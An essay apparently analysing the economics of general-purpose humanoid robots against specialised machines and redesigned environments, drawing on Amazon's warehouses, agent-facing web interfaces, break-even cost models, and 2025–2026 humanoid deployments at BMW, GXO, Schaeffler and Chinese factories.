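Vulcan's results are good but leave a lot of work for people. Between January and March 2025, it picked 4,690 of the 5,157 items it attempted (90.9%). In about 19.4% of requests, it could not plan a way to get the item out, so those requests went to a person without an attempt. If the success rate applies to all the remaining requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of the total.

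When a robot misses an item, the whole shelving unit may also have to make another trip to a station with a person, which adds traffic to the warehouse floor. This is the interdependence that Agrawal and colleagues describe, and here it occurs in a building that Amazon designed for robots. Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

Parcels are easier for robots to handle than loose products because each one already has a box or bag and a label. Even so, Robin, Amazon's parcel-sorting arm, sometimes fails. Amazon raised its success rate from 92.28% to 93.73% by training a model on past grasps to predict which new ones would work. Sparrow, the arm that handles loose products, uses a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data), which reduces the need to write separate rules for each product. So Amazon is adopting more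 general software while keeping specialised robot bodies.

Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, goes further. Amazon planned it for automation from the start, whereas it had previously added robots gradually to existing workflows (McKay, *Amazon Unveils Next-Gen Robotic Warehouses*). The site has five floors and more than 3 million square feet, and its storage system can hold over 30 million items. Amazon says in its announcement that its next-generation sites process orders up to 25% faster. It was also aiming for a 25% improvement in the cost of serving customers at peak times.

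Shreveport will still employ 2,500 people once it is fully running. Amazon expects sites like it to need 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Moulin quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that warehouse robots will save Amazon $10 billion a year by 2030. If that is roughly right, changing the surroundings has paid off many times over.

Redesigning a process also has risks. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a new Amazon system that coordinates several robotic arms at one station. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using it in its operations, although the company said the underlying technology would still be used elsewhere. A general-purpose robot that performs poorly at one station might still be useful at another.

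Workers may also lose some control. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, says that automation has usually happened away from workers, but Amazon's robots operate close to them and can dictate the pace. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electrification had the opposite effect, letting factory workers set the pace that the steam engine had previously set.

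Premise 2 also groups a building's structure, furniture, containers and software together as one thing. Amazon says it designed its new robotic systems to fit into its existing buildings as well as new ones. It can replace the shelves, bins and workstations without changing the building's structure. A defender of humanoids who compares the cost of a robot with the cost of a new building is therefore using the most expensive alternative.

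### Who can afford to rebuild

Amazon has an advantage over most robot buyers because it controls the whole process and can run thousands of robots on one site. A firm pays for a redesign once per site, but it pays extra for versatility with every robot it buys. Moulin puts the price of a humanoid at $50,000 to $250,000, so a thousand would cost $50 million to $250 million, which could pay for a great deal of rebuilding.

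For a household, by contrast, installing a lift for a wheeled robot could easily cost more than buying 1X's Neo. Rebuilding a house for one machine would make little sense unless the people living there also wanted the lift. Rebuilding a small workshop where the work changes every week would make little sense either. Moulin accepts that humanoids could make sense where tasks vary widely and the space suits human bodies, if they become much cheaper and more capable.

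Between these extremes, much depends on who owns the building. A tenant usually can't move walls or install a lift, and may not stay long enough to benefit. According to Moulin, most makers of purpose-built robots promise that their systems will pay for themselves in about five years. A company with three years left on its lease would lose money on that schedule unless it could take the equipment along, which would be much easier with a humanoid.

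Sites also differ, so engineers often have to repeat much of the work at each one. The cost of getting a robot to work at a given site, called integration cost, is therefore one of the strongest arguments for premise 2. It includes engineering, fixtures, safety equipment and software, and with conventional industrial robots it often exceeds the price of the robot. Foundation's head had this cost in mind when comparing slow retrofits with a humanoid that quickly fits into an existing site.

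But a humanoid has integration costs too. Somebody has to connect it to the system that assigns work, give it a place to charge, and decide what happens when it drops something. For now, it may also need a separate work area. The maker's comparison includes almost none of these costs, though it includes the full cost of adapting the site for the other kind of robot.

Some builders in East Asia are trying a cheaper way to adapt buildings to robots. In 2022 the South Korean internet company Naver opened a headquarters near Seoul where about a hundred wheeled robots deliver parcels and coffee, using a lift system reserved for them. Japan's economy ministry has promoted what it calls robot-friendly environments, and an industry body there publishes standards that let robots from different makers call lifts and pass through security doors.

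Such a standard reduces integration costs because a robot maker can do the work once and reuse it in every building that follows the standard. It also lets a robot call the lift without pressing a button. Connecting software to an existing lift is a much smaller job than building a lift shaft, so the approach could also suit older buildings. Naver, however, built its headquarters for its own use. A landlord would pay for the same features while the tenants got most of the benefit from using robots, and might not install them unless tenants would pay higher rent.

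Premise 2 therefore seems right for old houses, rented buildings and sites with only a few robots, but wrong for large operations with repetitive work and an owner who controls the process. Judging by electrification, the second group will probably grow as old buildings wear out, though that could take decades.

### The same choice on the web

Software offers a faster test, because a company can rebuild a website in weeks. People designed websites for human eyes and hands. An AI agent can adapt to a website by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, as the agents in World of Bits did. Or the site's owner can change the surroundings by offering an application programming interface (API), which lets other software request data or actions directly.

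Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that researchers have put too much effort into adapting agents to websites built for people. An agent that works from screenshots misses whatever is not on the screen, such as the options in a closed menu. It can read the page's underlying code instead, but much of that code only controls how the page looks, and the code for one page can run to more than a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading 20 such pages for a task would cost about $40.

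Interfaces built for people also create conflict between agents and site owners. Agents load pages that are expensive to serve, so owners add puzzles to keep automated visitors out. As agents improve, the puzzles get harder, and some people can no longer solve them. An agent inside someone's browser may also have access to their passwords and credit cards.

Lù and colleagues argue that existing APIs are only a partial solution. These APIs offer far fewer actions than the website does, and often lack simple ones such as sorting a list of products. When the API can't do something, the agent has to go back to the website's visual interface. Owners also limit how often other software can use their APIs. An agent with a powerful access key might bypass password prompts and two-factor checks that would stop it on the website.

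Lù and colleagues therefore propose a third kind of interface, built for agents. It would give an agent only the information it needs and could allow more actions than an API but fewer than a person can take. A shared standard would make the same action work on every site, and a queue could stop agents from slowing a site down for people. The user could pause the agent at any time and change its task. They deliberately offer no prototype, since they think many groups should design the interface together.

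One of their suggestions, which has no close parallel in buildings, is that AI coding agents could write much of the new interface, making it cheaper for owners to adopt. Better AI therefore both improves agents' ability to use human websites and lowers the cost of replacing those sites.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, the economist David Rothschild calls screen-operating agents an unsustainable basis for wide adoption. Many businesses already try to restrict them. He expects people to have assistant agents that deal directly with companies' own agents and APIs. He describes firms first using AI inside existing workflows, then shifting effort within those workflows, and finally rebuilding them. The last stage could include products that cost less than a cent and that no person would take the time to buy.

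That is close to the history of electric motors, but site owners will only rebuild if they want to. A shop that earns money from advertising may not welcome an agent that skips the adverts. Rothschild recognises that large platforms can keep their market power by restricting how agents communicate with outside services. A screen-operating agent is useful where the owner has not cooperated, much as a humanoid is useful to a tenant whose landlord will not install a lift.

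Screen-operating agents have also improved quickly. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, the best model in 2024 completed about 12% of tasks, while people completed about 72%. In September 2025 Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version, and later models have scored higher. As these agents improve, the need for a second version of every website becomes less urgent, although cost and security would remain reasons to want one.

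Work on the alternative has continued nonetheless. The survey *Agentic Web* (2025) describes agents that act as users of ordinary sites, but also NLWeb, which encourages publishers to offer access points for agents. Later that year, *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) took up the proposal by Lù and colleagues with VOIX, a framework in which a site declares what an agent can do there. In October 2026, *Web$hell* (2026) proposed a single interface for agents, so after more than a year of work there was still no standard that everybody used.

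Agents seem to do better when a site offers an interface made for software. A 2026 comparison by Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, cited in *Web$hell*, gave agents the same shopping tasks through different interfaces. Agents that read ordinary web pages did worse and used more tokens than those with software interfaces. But the shops were simulations that offered every interface, and an agent on the real web can use only the ones a site provides.

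For now, neither route is displacing the other. Lù and colleagues describe hybrid agents that switch between API calls and the browser within a single task, so they can use the more efficient API where one exists and the browser for everything else. The choice of interface also doesn't determine whether the software is an agent. An interface built for software removes the need to read a screen and simulate clicks, but something still has to decide which flight to book.

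## When one general machine costs less than several specialised ones

Premise 3, that one general machine costs less than many specialised ones across a range of tasks, raises a version of an old question in economics. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. A full-time nail-maker could make 300,000 nails a year, but in the remote Scottish Highlands he could not have sold even a thousand, which was one day's output. Farmers there had to do their own butchering, baking and brewing.

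In 1951 the economist George Stigler applied the same idea to firms. In a young industry, firms do most steps of production themselves, because no single step provides enough work to support a specialist supplier. As the industry grows, specialists take over the steps that are cheaper at high volume. If robots follow this pattern, general machines should do best where there is little of each kind of work, and lose tasks to specialised machines as the amount of work grows.

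### The break-even amount of work

Suppose a site needs *H* human-equivalent hours of a task each year, where one such hour is the work a person would do in an hour. A specialised machine costs *F* + *vH* a year and a general one costs *a* + *gH*, where *F* and *a* are yearly set-up costs and *v* and *g* are costs per human-equivalent hour. The purchase price is part of *F* for the specialised machine, which can do nothing else, but part of *g* for the general one, which can spend the rest of its time on other tasks.

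The two machines cost the same when

*H*\* = (*F* − *a*) / (*g* − *v*)

and above *H*\* the specialised machine is cheaper. This assumes that the specialised machine costs more to set up and less to run, which is the usual reason for buying one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a general robot costs $36,000 a year and works 6,000 hours at half human speed. It then does 3,000 human-equivalent hours of work, so *g* is $12. If *F* is $60,000, *a* is $10,000 and *v* is $2, then *H*\* is 50,000/10 = 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half full-time jobs.

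The person who does the job now is a third option. At 1,000 hours a year, the general robot costs $10,000 + $12,000, or $22 an hour, so a worker who costs the employer $20 an hour is cheaper. For a worker who costs *w* an hour, the robot is cheaper only above *a*/(*w* − *g*) hours a year, which is 1,250 hours at $20 an hour. The general robot is therefore the cheapest of the three only between 1,250 and 5,000 hours a year.

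Better AI could change these limits by making the general robot faster or by making specialised machines cheaper to design and set up. The table shows what happens if the robot reaches full human speed, if *F* halves, and if both happen.

| | General robot is cheaper than a $20 worker above | Specialised machine is cheaper than the general robot above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half human speed | 1,250 hours | 5,000 hours |
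| Full human speed | 714 hours | 12,500 hours |
| Half human speed, *F* halved | 1,250 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Full human speed, *F* halved | 714 hours | 5,000 hours |

With these numbers, the two improvements cancel out at the upper limit. If *F* fell below $22,500 while the robot stayed at half speed, the general robot would not be the cheapest option for any amount of work. So progress in AI alone doesn't guarantee that general machines will win, because the outcome depends on whether AI lowers *g* faster than it lowers *F*.

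AI is already lowering the software equivalent of *F*. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) studies SAT solvers, programs that work out whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. AI agents write a solver specialised for one kind of problem, which requires paying for the language model and waiting for the agent to finish. The specialised solver makes up for the wait if it is faster than the general one and has enough problems to solve. If the general solver needs 10 seconds per problem, the specialised one needs 5, and the agent takes an hour to write it, the time saved equals the wait after 720 problems.

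A machine is harder to specialise than a program because somebody still has to build, test and install it. AI can reduce the engineering hours in *F* but not the price of steel. General-purpose designs therefore have a better chance against specialised ones in hardware than in software, at least until robots do much of the building too.

### Keeping the robot busy

The $12 an hour depends on the robot working all 6,000 hours. A task of 1,000 human-equivalent hours uses only a third of the robot's time. If the owner has no other work for it, that task has to cover the whole $36,000, and the cost rises from $22 to $46 an hour.

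Suppose instead that the site has three different tasks of 1,000 hours each. One general robot could do all three for $66,000 a year, made up of $36,000 for the robot and $10,000 for each of three set-ups. Three specialised machines would cost $62,000 each, or $186,000 in total. This is the strongest case for premise 3, and it depends on the site having several small tasks rather than one large one. A worker paid $20 an hour would still do the same work for $60,000, so the robot also has to get a little faster or a little cheaper to set up to match that.

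The tasks also have to fit into one schedule. In a restaurant, cooking, serving and washing-up all peak at about the same time, so a single robot might be idle in the afternoon and unable to keep up at eight in the evening. A robot that works 6,000 hours a year runs for more than 16 hours every day, and few homes or shops have enough work to fill that time. Switching between tasks also takes time. For example, a robot that has cleaned a toilet needs a thorough wash before it makes lunch.

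Tasks can also change during the year. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026), a theoretical paper on robots and the location of factories, gives a formula for the smallest production run worth making:

Minimum batch = (*C*<sub>fixed</sub> + *C*<sub>switch</sub>) / (*p* − *c*)

Here *p* is the price of one unit, *c* is the cost of making one more, and *C*<sub>switch</sub> is the cost of changing to a new product. With traditional automation, that change can take days or weeks of retooling, reprogramming and recalibration. A robot that adapted in minutes would bring the switching cost close to zero, making much smaller runs profitable.

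The same effect raises *H*\*. In the first example, suppose the task changes four times a year, and each change costs $15,000 with the specialised machine and $2,000 with the general one. This adds $52,000 to the specialised machine's yearly disadvantage and raises *H*\* from 5,000 to 10,200 hours.

Two things weaken this argument for general bodies. *C*<sub>fixed</sub> remains however adaptable the robot is, so the minimum batch never falls to zero. And much of the saving comes from software that adapts quickly, which could control an ordinary robot arm as well as a humanoid. An arm still needs a new gripper or fixture for some products, so a general body keeps an advantage where switching products requires large physical changes.

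### How much flexibility is enough

A buyer can choose a machine that does several tasks but not all of them. The best-known analysis of this intermediate option comes from car manufacturing. In *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, Jordan and Graves (1991) asked how many different models each car plant should be able to build, given that sales forecasts made one to three years ahead had typically been wrong by about 40%. *Management Science* published a version in 1995.

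Their main example has ten products and ten plants. Each plant can build 100 units, and demand for each product averages 100 but varies independently, with a standard deviation of 40. If each plant builds only its own product, some plants sit partly idle while others turn customers away. A computer simulation drew random demands many times, assigned production to meet as much of the demand as possible, and averaged the sales:

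| Arrangement | Products per plant | Expected sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each plant builds one product | 1 | 853 |
| Plants share products in five separate pairs | 2 | 896 |
| Plants share products in one closed chain | 2 | 950 |
| Every plant builds everything | 10 | 954 |

In the chain, each plant builds its own product and the previous plant's, so plant 2 also builds plant 1's product, and plant 1 also builds plant 10's. If one product sells badly, its plant can take on more of its neighbour's work, which frees the neighbour to help the next plant along. Spare capacity can therefore reach a product on the far side of the chain, although no plant builds more than two products. The chain provides about 96% of the benefit of total flexibility with 10 extra assignments instead of 90.

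The arrangement matters as much as the amount of flexibility. In the five pairs, each plant also builds two products, but spare capacity can't leave the pair, so the gain is less than half as large as in the chain. Leaving out only the last link, which closes the chain, reduces sales from 950 to 929.

Jordan and Graves also tried this on sixteen General Motors vehicles, with figures adjusted to protect company data. Letting every plant build every vehicle would have raised expected sales from 1.76 million to 1.92 million. That would have needed 110 new assignments of vehicles to plants, but six well-chosen ones gave 94% of the increase. Many different sets of six worked about equally well, so the company could have picked a cheap one that kept similar vehicles together.

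A hospital could have one type of machine that moves meals and linen, another that moves linen and waste, and a third that moves waste and meals. If the number of meals suddenly rose, all three types could help, either by moving meals or by taking over linen and waste from the machines that do. None of them would need to be able to do other hospital jobs, such as making beds. This is a serious problem for the choice Figure's Brett Adcock offers between millions of robot types and a single humanoid.

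But the result concerns large workloads that vary. Every product in the main example has enough demand, on average, to fill a plant. A household may need only ten minutes a day of each of thirty tasks, so a chain of machines that each do two tasks wouldn't make sense. Limited flexibility is a good substitute for a general machine where a site has plenty of each kind of work but can't predict how much.

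### What happened with computer chips

Manufacturing scale also matters, because *F* includes two costs. One is the cost of designing the machine, *D*, which the maker can spread over all *N* sites that use it. The other is the cost of buying and installing it at one site, *I*. So *F* = *D*/*N* + *I*.

Suppose *D* is $4 million a year and *I* is $20,000. With 100 sites, *F* is $60,000 and *H*\* is 5,000 hours, as before. With 10 sites, *F* is $420,000 and *H*\* is 41,000 hours, so hardly any site would buy the machine. With 1,000 sites, *F* is $24,000 and *H*\* is 1,400 hours. As in Smith's point about nails, a task can be rare at every site and still support a specialised machine if enough sites need it.

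A general robot has design costs too, but its maker can spread them over buyers with different tasks. Selling to more buyers can also give the maker more production experience, which lowers the cost of each robot. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. If robot costs fell at that rate, a design with 1,000 times the total output of another would cost about a ninth as much per robot to make.

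This advantage is easy to overstate. Humanoids and specialised robots use many of the same motors, batteries, cameras and chips, so experience in making those parts lowers the cost of both. Some specialised machines, such as robot vacuums, also have larger markets than any humanoid.

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth compare universal computer processors, which can run almost any program, with specialised ones that run fewer programs much faster. For decades, sales of universal processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. Specialised chips could not easily do the same, because each had a smaller market over which to spread its design costs. In 2018, producing a specialised chip cost about $80 million with the latest technology, or about $30 million with older technology.

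Their model compares spending the same money on a specialised chip, which is fast but stays the same until it is replaced, or on a series of universal chips that keep improving. The faster universal chips improve, the sooner they catch up. At the peak, their performance for a given price rose by 48% a year, a rate that would make them about 50 times better after a decade. Between 2008 and 2013, it rose by only 8% a year, which would make them about twice as good over the same period.

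| Speed of the specialised chip compared with a universal one | Chips needed to pay off at 48% a year | Chips needed to pay off at 8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Once universal processors began improving more slowly, a specialised chip twice as fast as a universal one needed about as many buyers as a chip 100 times as fast had needed before. Large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba were among the first to invest in their own specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth expected other users to stay on slowly improving universal processors because they would gain little from specialising, had too small a market, or could not coordinate their demand.

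Rapid improvement in general robots lowers *g* during the life of the specialised machine. If *g* starts at $12 and falls by 20% a year, it averages about $8 over five years, and *H*\* rises from 5,000 to about 8,200 hours. A buyer who expects general robots to improve that quickly has a reason not to commit to a specialised machine now, but that reason weakens when progress slows. This supports the timing in RethinkX's forecast that humanoids will dominate for about a decade, after which specialised forms may return.

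The comparison is imperfect because universal processors were already useful and profitable while they improved, whereas a general robot has to do enough paid work to finance its own improvement. Graphics processors (GPUs) also don't fit neatly into either the general or the specialised category. Engineers designed them for graphics, but AI researchers adapted their methods to use them, and in 2017 NVIDIA estimated that one image-recognition network ran at least 35 times faster on a GPU than on a universal processor. GPUs now handle a wide range of calculations, but they still often need a universal processor to run the operating system. The equivalent for robots might be a few widely used bodies, each good at a broad group of tasks, rather than one general body.

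### One vision system for one firm or for everyone

The best estimates of how scale affects automation come from computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks American businesses could save money by automating. In their example, a bakery's five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients look fresh. A camera and a trained model could do this, but would save only about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost.

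The study repeats this comparison for the whole economy in four steps:

1. The researchers went through a US government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and identified 420 that depend on vision, such as inspecting products for defects.
2. They surveyed people who knew each job to find out how accurate a replacement would have to be.
3. They estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to that standard and running it for five years. Engineering cost $1.765 million at the start and about $243,000 a year for maintenance, with data and computing on top.
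4. They compared this cost with the pay for the task at firms of each size, and counted the task as worth automating if the system was cheaper.

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Only 23% of that pay was for tasks that individual firms could profitably automate. Changing the cost assumptions one at a time raised that share to 33% at most. The share would be only 49% even if data and computing were free and a small team could do the engineering for $165,000 plus yearly maintenance, because so many tasks are spread thinly across small firms.

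Sharing made a much bigger difference. If one system did each task for the entire economy, tasks accounting for 88% of the pay would be worth automating. Sharing within a narrow industry would achieve most of that gain. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because signing up thousands of firms is expensive and many would not want to share their data. They expected much of the spread of computer vision to come from cheaper systems instead. But even if costs halved every year, half of the vision tasks would not be worth automating until 2026. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the study, therefore expects automation to slow after an initial phase, until costs drop sharply or new business models appear.

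Four of the researchers returned to the subject in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), using a different model in which firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. To measure what accuracy costs, they trained vision models under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size. They estimated that a small system could replace about 80% of the labour in a simple yes-or-no task, and a medium-sized one about 91%. For a task with 500 categories to tell apart, the figures were 35% and 75%. The last few percentage points of accuracy are often the most expensive, so a firm may do better to keep a person for the difficult cases.

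In the new model, firms acting alone would automate work that accounts for only 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises to 96.7% if each industry group shares its systems, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does. The two studies calculate costs differently, so the fall from 23% to 10.8% does not mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. In both studies, sharing a system makes far more of the work worth automating.

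Both studies also treat AI as something that firms adapt to one task at a time. Svanberg and colleagues recognised that a general model able to do a task without further training would cut costs, but thought such models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely. One reason was that they expected progress in general models to slow, which looks doubtful after the advances of 2025 and 2026. They also argued that a general model can't draw on a manufacturer's own catalogue of spare parts unless the manufacturer provides the data, and that argument has held up better.

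There are two ways to spread a fixed cost, which matters for premise 3. A specialised system can do one task for many customers, or a general machine can do many tasks for one customer. Software makes the first way easy, since thousands of bakeries could send pictures of their flour to the same model. But a machine that throws out the spoiled flour has to stand in the bakery, where other customers can't use it. General bodies therefore have a stronger economic case than these studies of software might suggest, particularly at sites too small to keep a specialised machine busy.

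### Small firms

Small firms rarely use robots. According to Daily Sabah's *EU data 7 percent of enterprises used robots last year* (2019), 5% of EU firms with 10 to 49 employees used robots in 2018, compared with 12% of those with 50 to 249 and 25% of larger ones. A table from INE, Spain's statistics office, shows a similar pattern, with 7.4%, 14.4% and 24.6%.

Newer figures suggest the gap has lasted. Eurofound's *Automation, AI and the future of work* reports that the share of EU firms using robots fell from 6.7% in 2018 to 6.3% in 2022, although installations grew. Firms that already had robots were buying more. In Germany, one of the world's most automated countries, Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2020) found that only 1.55% of plants used robots in 2018, and that the top 5% of those plants owned more than half of all robots.

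*Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses a US government survey of more than 300,000 firms covering 2016 to 2018. The survey defined robots as reprogrammable, multipurpose machines, and dedicated equipment as machines that automatically carry out a single preset task. Only 2% of firms used robots, while 19.6% used dedicated equipment. The firms with robots tended to be large, and together they employed 15.7% of workers.

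So the more versatile kind of machine was about a tenth as common. This is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it seems, because industrial robots are versatile mainly in principle. They can do many tasks, but engineers fit each one out for a single task. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that this integration work can cost up to four times the price of the robot itself. Such a robot has a high *F*, however it is classified in the survey. Most of the firms with robots (88%) also had dedicated equipment.

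The many small firms without robots are the most obvious market for general machines. They often have several small tasks, none large enough to justify a specialised machine, and no engineers to install one. But not every firm without a robot is a potential customer. In the American survey, the main reasons firms gave for not using these technologies more were that the technologies did not suit the business and that they cost too much to introduce. An accountant's office, for example, may have very little physical work.

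Where a small firm does have suitable work, the cost of setting up each task could matter more than the robot's speed. At 1,000 hours a year, the general robot in the first example costs $22 an hour, of which $10 is set-up. Doubling its speed would reduce the total to $16. Cutting the set-up cost from $10,000 to $2,000 would reduce the total to $14, even at half human speed. That might be possible if an employee could teach the robot without an engineer.

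## What robots are doing at work in 2026

Humanoids are still a very small part of the robot market, although sales are growing quickly. According to IFR (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in operation to a record 5 million. Makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. The market research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (cited in Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*).

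IDC estimates that about 70% of those humanoids went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. The data-collection centres use robots to produce training data for other robots, so some of the demand for humanoids comes from the effort to make them useful. The remaining 30%, or about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. If factories kept installing industrial robots at the 2025 rate, they added about 40 for each humanoid that started work.

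Another firm, Counterpoint Research (2026), counts 22,000 humanoids for the same six months and sorts them differently. More than 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and data production, and about 19% to service and guidance. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing 5%, which together come to roughly 4,000 robots. Counterpoint counts more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, bringing the total for the year so far to over 38,000. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), which reports those third-quarter figures, attributes most of the growth to robots serving the public in parks, shops and other venues.

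Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and automotive uses would take 72% of installations in 2027, roughly four times their share in the first half of 2026.

All these counts are approximate. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) found estimates for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's count of just over 13,000, while IDC counted about 18,500. The firms agree that sales are rising fast and that few of the robots do industrial work.

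Low sales of humanoids are weak evidence against premise 3, because nobody has yet been able to buy one that does many jobs reliably. The tasks that humanoids already do at work are more useful evidence.

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the company's second-generation robot, Figure 02, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, starting in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, three per cycle, and conventional six-axis robots then welded them. Over an 11-month deployment, it loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running time.

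Figure set three targets for the robot: complete a full cycle in 84 seconds, put all three parts in the right place in more than 99% of cycles, and get through a shift without needing anyone to pause or reset it. The company does not say whether the robot met any of them.

Its totals allow a rough check on the speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which over 1,250 hours is an average of 150 seconds per cycle. That output is a little over half of what an 84-second cycle would allow. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, so it could still have met the target while it was moving.

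Figure started testing the robot on this one task at the plant within six months of first getting the model running, and reached full deployment within ten. The gap of about four months is shorter than the 12 to 18 months that Foundation's head gave for conventional retrofits, but much longer than the overnight re-skilling that RethinkX describes.

Figure's public statements also made the project sound more impressive than it was. In February 2025 Adcock said a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours. After that, a single robot did the same limited task during live production.

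The job made little use of the human shape. Figure estimates that the robot walked more than 200 miles, or about 11 metres per cycle, which wheels could have covered if the floor was level. The part that failed most often was the forearm, where engineers had to fit three directions of movement into a tight space and keep it cool. A machine built only to load sheet metal would not need such a slim wrist.

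BMW's next project with Figure involves a different task and a newer robot. The Figure 03 will take unsorted components out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure has retired the earlier model, so BMW is not moving the same robot from one job to another. In BMW's announcement, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka calls humanoids a "complement to existing automation".

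### Carrying totes at GXO and Schaeffler

Agility's Digit has been in commercial use for longer, nearly three years by the company's account. At the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the pilot there to late 2023 and the commercial contract to June 2024. Robotics & Automation News reported in November 2025 that Digit had moved 100,000 totes at the site.

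If Digit moved all 100,000 totes under the contract, it averaged about 270 per working day across the whole site. Sellers calls 100,000 a small volume for a large distribution centre. Mobile robots and conveyors do most of the transport, and Digit moves totes between them, which a person would otherwise do.

At a South Carolina factory owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts, Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says each trip takes about a minute and the robot works two four-hour shifts with a recharge in between. Agility's engineers map the site beforehand and specify, for each task, where the robot picks up, where it drops off and what kind of object it carries. The person who used to do the job became a supervisor.

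Agility says Digit moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler's sites with roughly 98% operational accuracy. The figures come from a disclosure the company had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares. If each tote took a minute, the work would take one robot about 420 hours.

The filing also gives prices for the next model, Digit 5. A customer can rent one for about $8,500 a month or buy it for about $200,000, with set-up and maintenance on top, according to Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Agility expects five-year revenue of about $535,000 from each robot it rents out and $400,000 from each one it sells. Sellers reports an average price of about $29,600 for humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, but many of those are small models for research and performances, which could not do Digit's job.

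Agility has put Digit's cost at $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays $20. At the new prices, that takes a lot of working hours:

| Hours worked per year | Cost per hour if rented | Cost per hour if bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,920 (eight hours every day) | $37 | $27 |
| 5,350 | $20 | $15 |
| 7,300 (twenty hours every day) | $15 | $11 |

So Digit 5 would cost more than $25 an hour on the schedule that the current robot works at Schaeffler. Agility intends it to work longer, with a target of 90 minutes of work per nine-minute charge. That is ten hours of work per hour of charging, at least twice the four to five hours that the IFR asked for in its position paper. But the hourly costs can be compared with a wage only if the robot works as fast as the person did.

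Some limits on Digit's use come from safety. The deployed robots have worked inside guarded cells, and at Schaeffler Digit stands behind a plexiglass barrier because it can't detect people nearby. NVIDIA nevertheless says on its customer page for Agility that Digit can work in human-built environments "without costly facility modification." Agility wants Digit 5 to work with fewer barriers by detecting people and avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, about twice as much as the current robot, so it would release more energy in a fall.

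Agility's Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, about as much as 11 people working full time for three years. Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Amazon, which invested in Agility in 2022, has completed several pilots but was not an active customer in June 2026. An Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that the company looked forward to working with Amazon again once the next model was out.

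### Trials in China

Chinese factories have tried humanoids on a wider range of jobs. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) covers the car plant of the electronics company Xiaomi. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, covers trials in clothing, electronics and car parts. The robot makers and factory owners supplied nearly all the results.

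| Task | Reported result | Comparison with a person | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting self-tapping nuts on both sides at Xiaomi | 98% success | One percentage point worse | Gasgoo |
| Sorting console covers and folding bins at Xiaomi | 90% success | None given | Gasgoo |
| Separating pieces of fabric for sewing | 97% success with one fabric and product type | None given | Xinhua |
| Work at an electronics manufacturer | 2,283 tasks in eight hours with no errors | None given | Xinhua |
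| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds per cycle | About 18 seconds | Xinhua |

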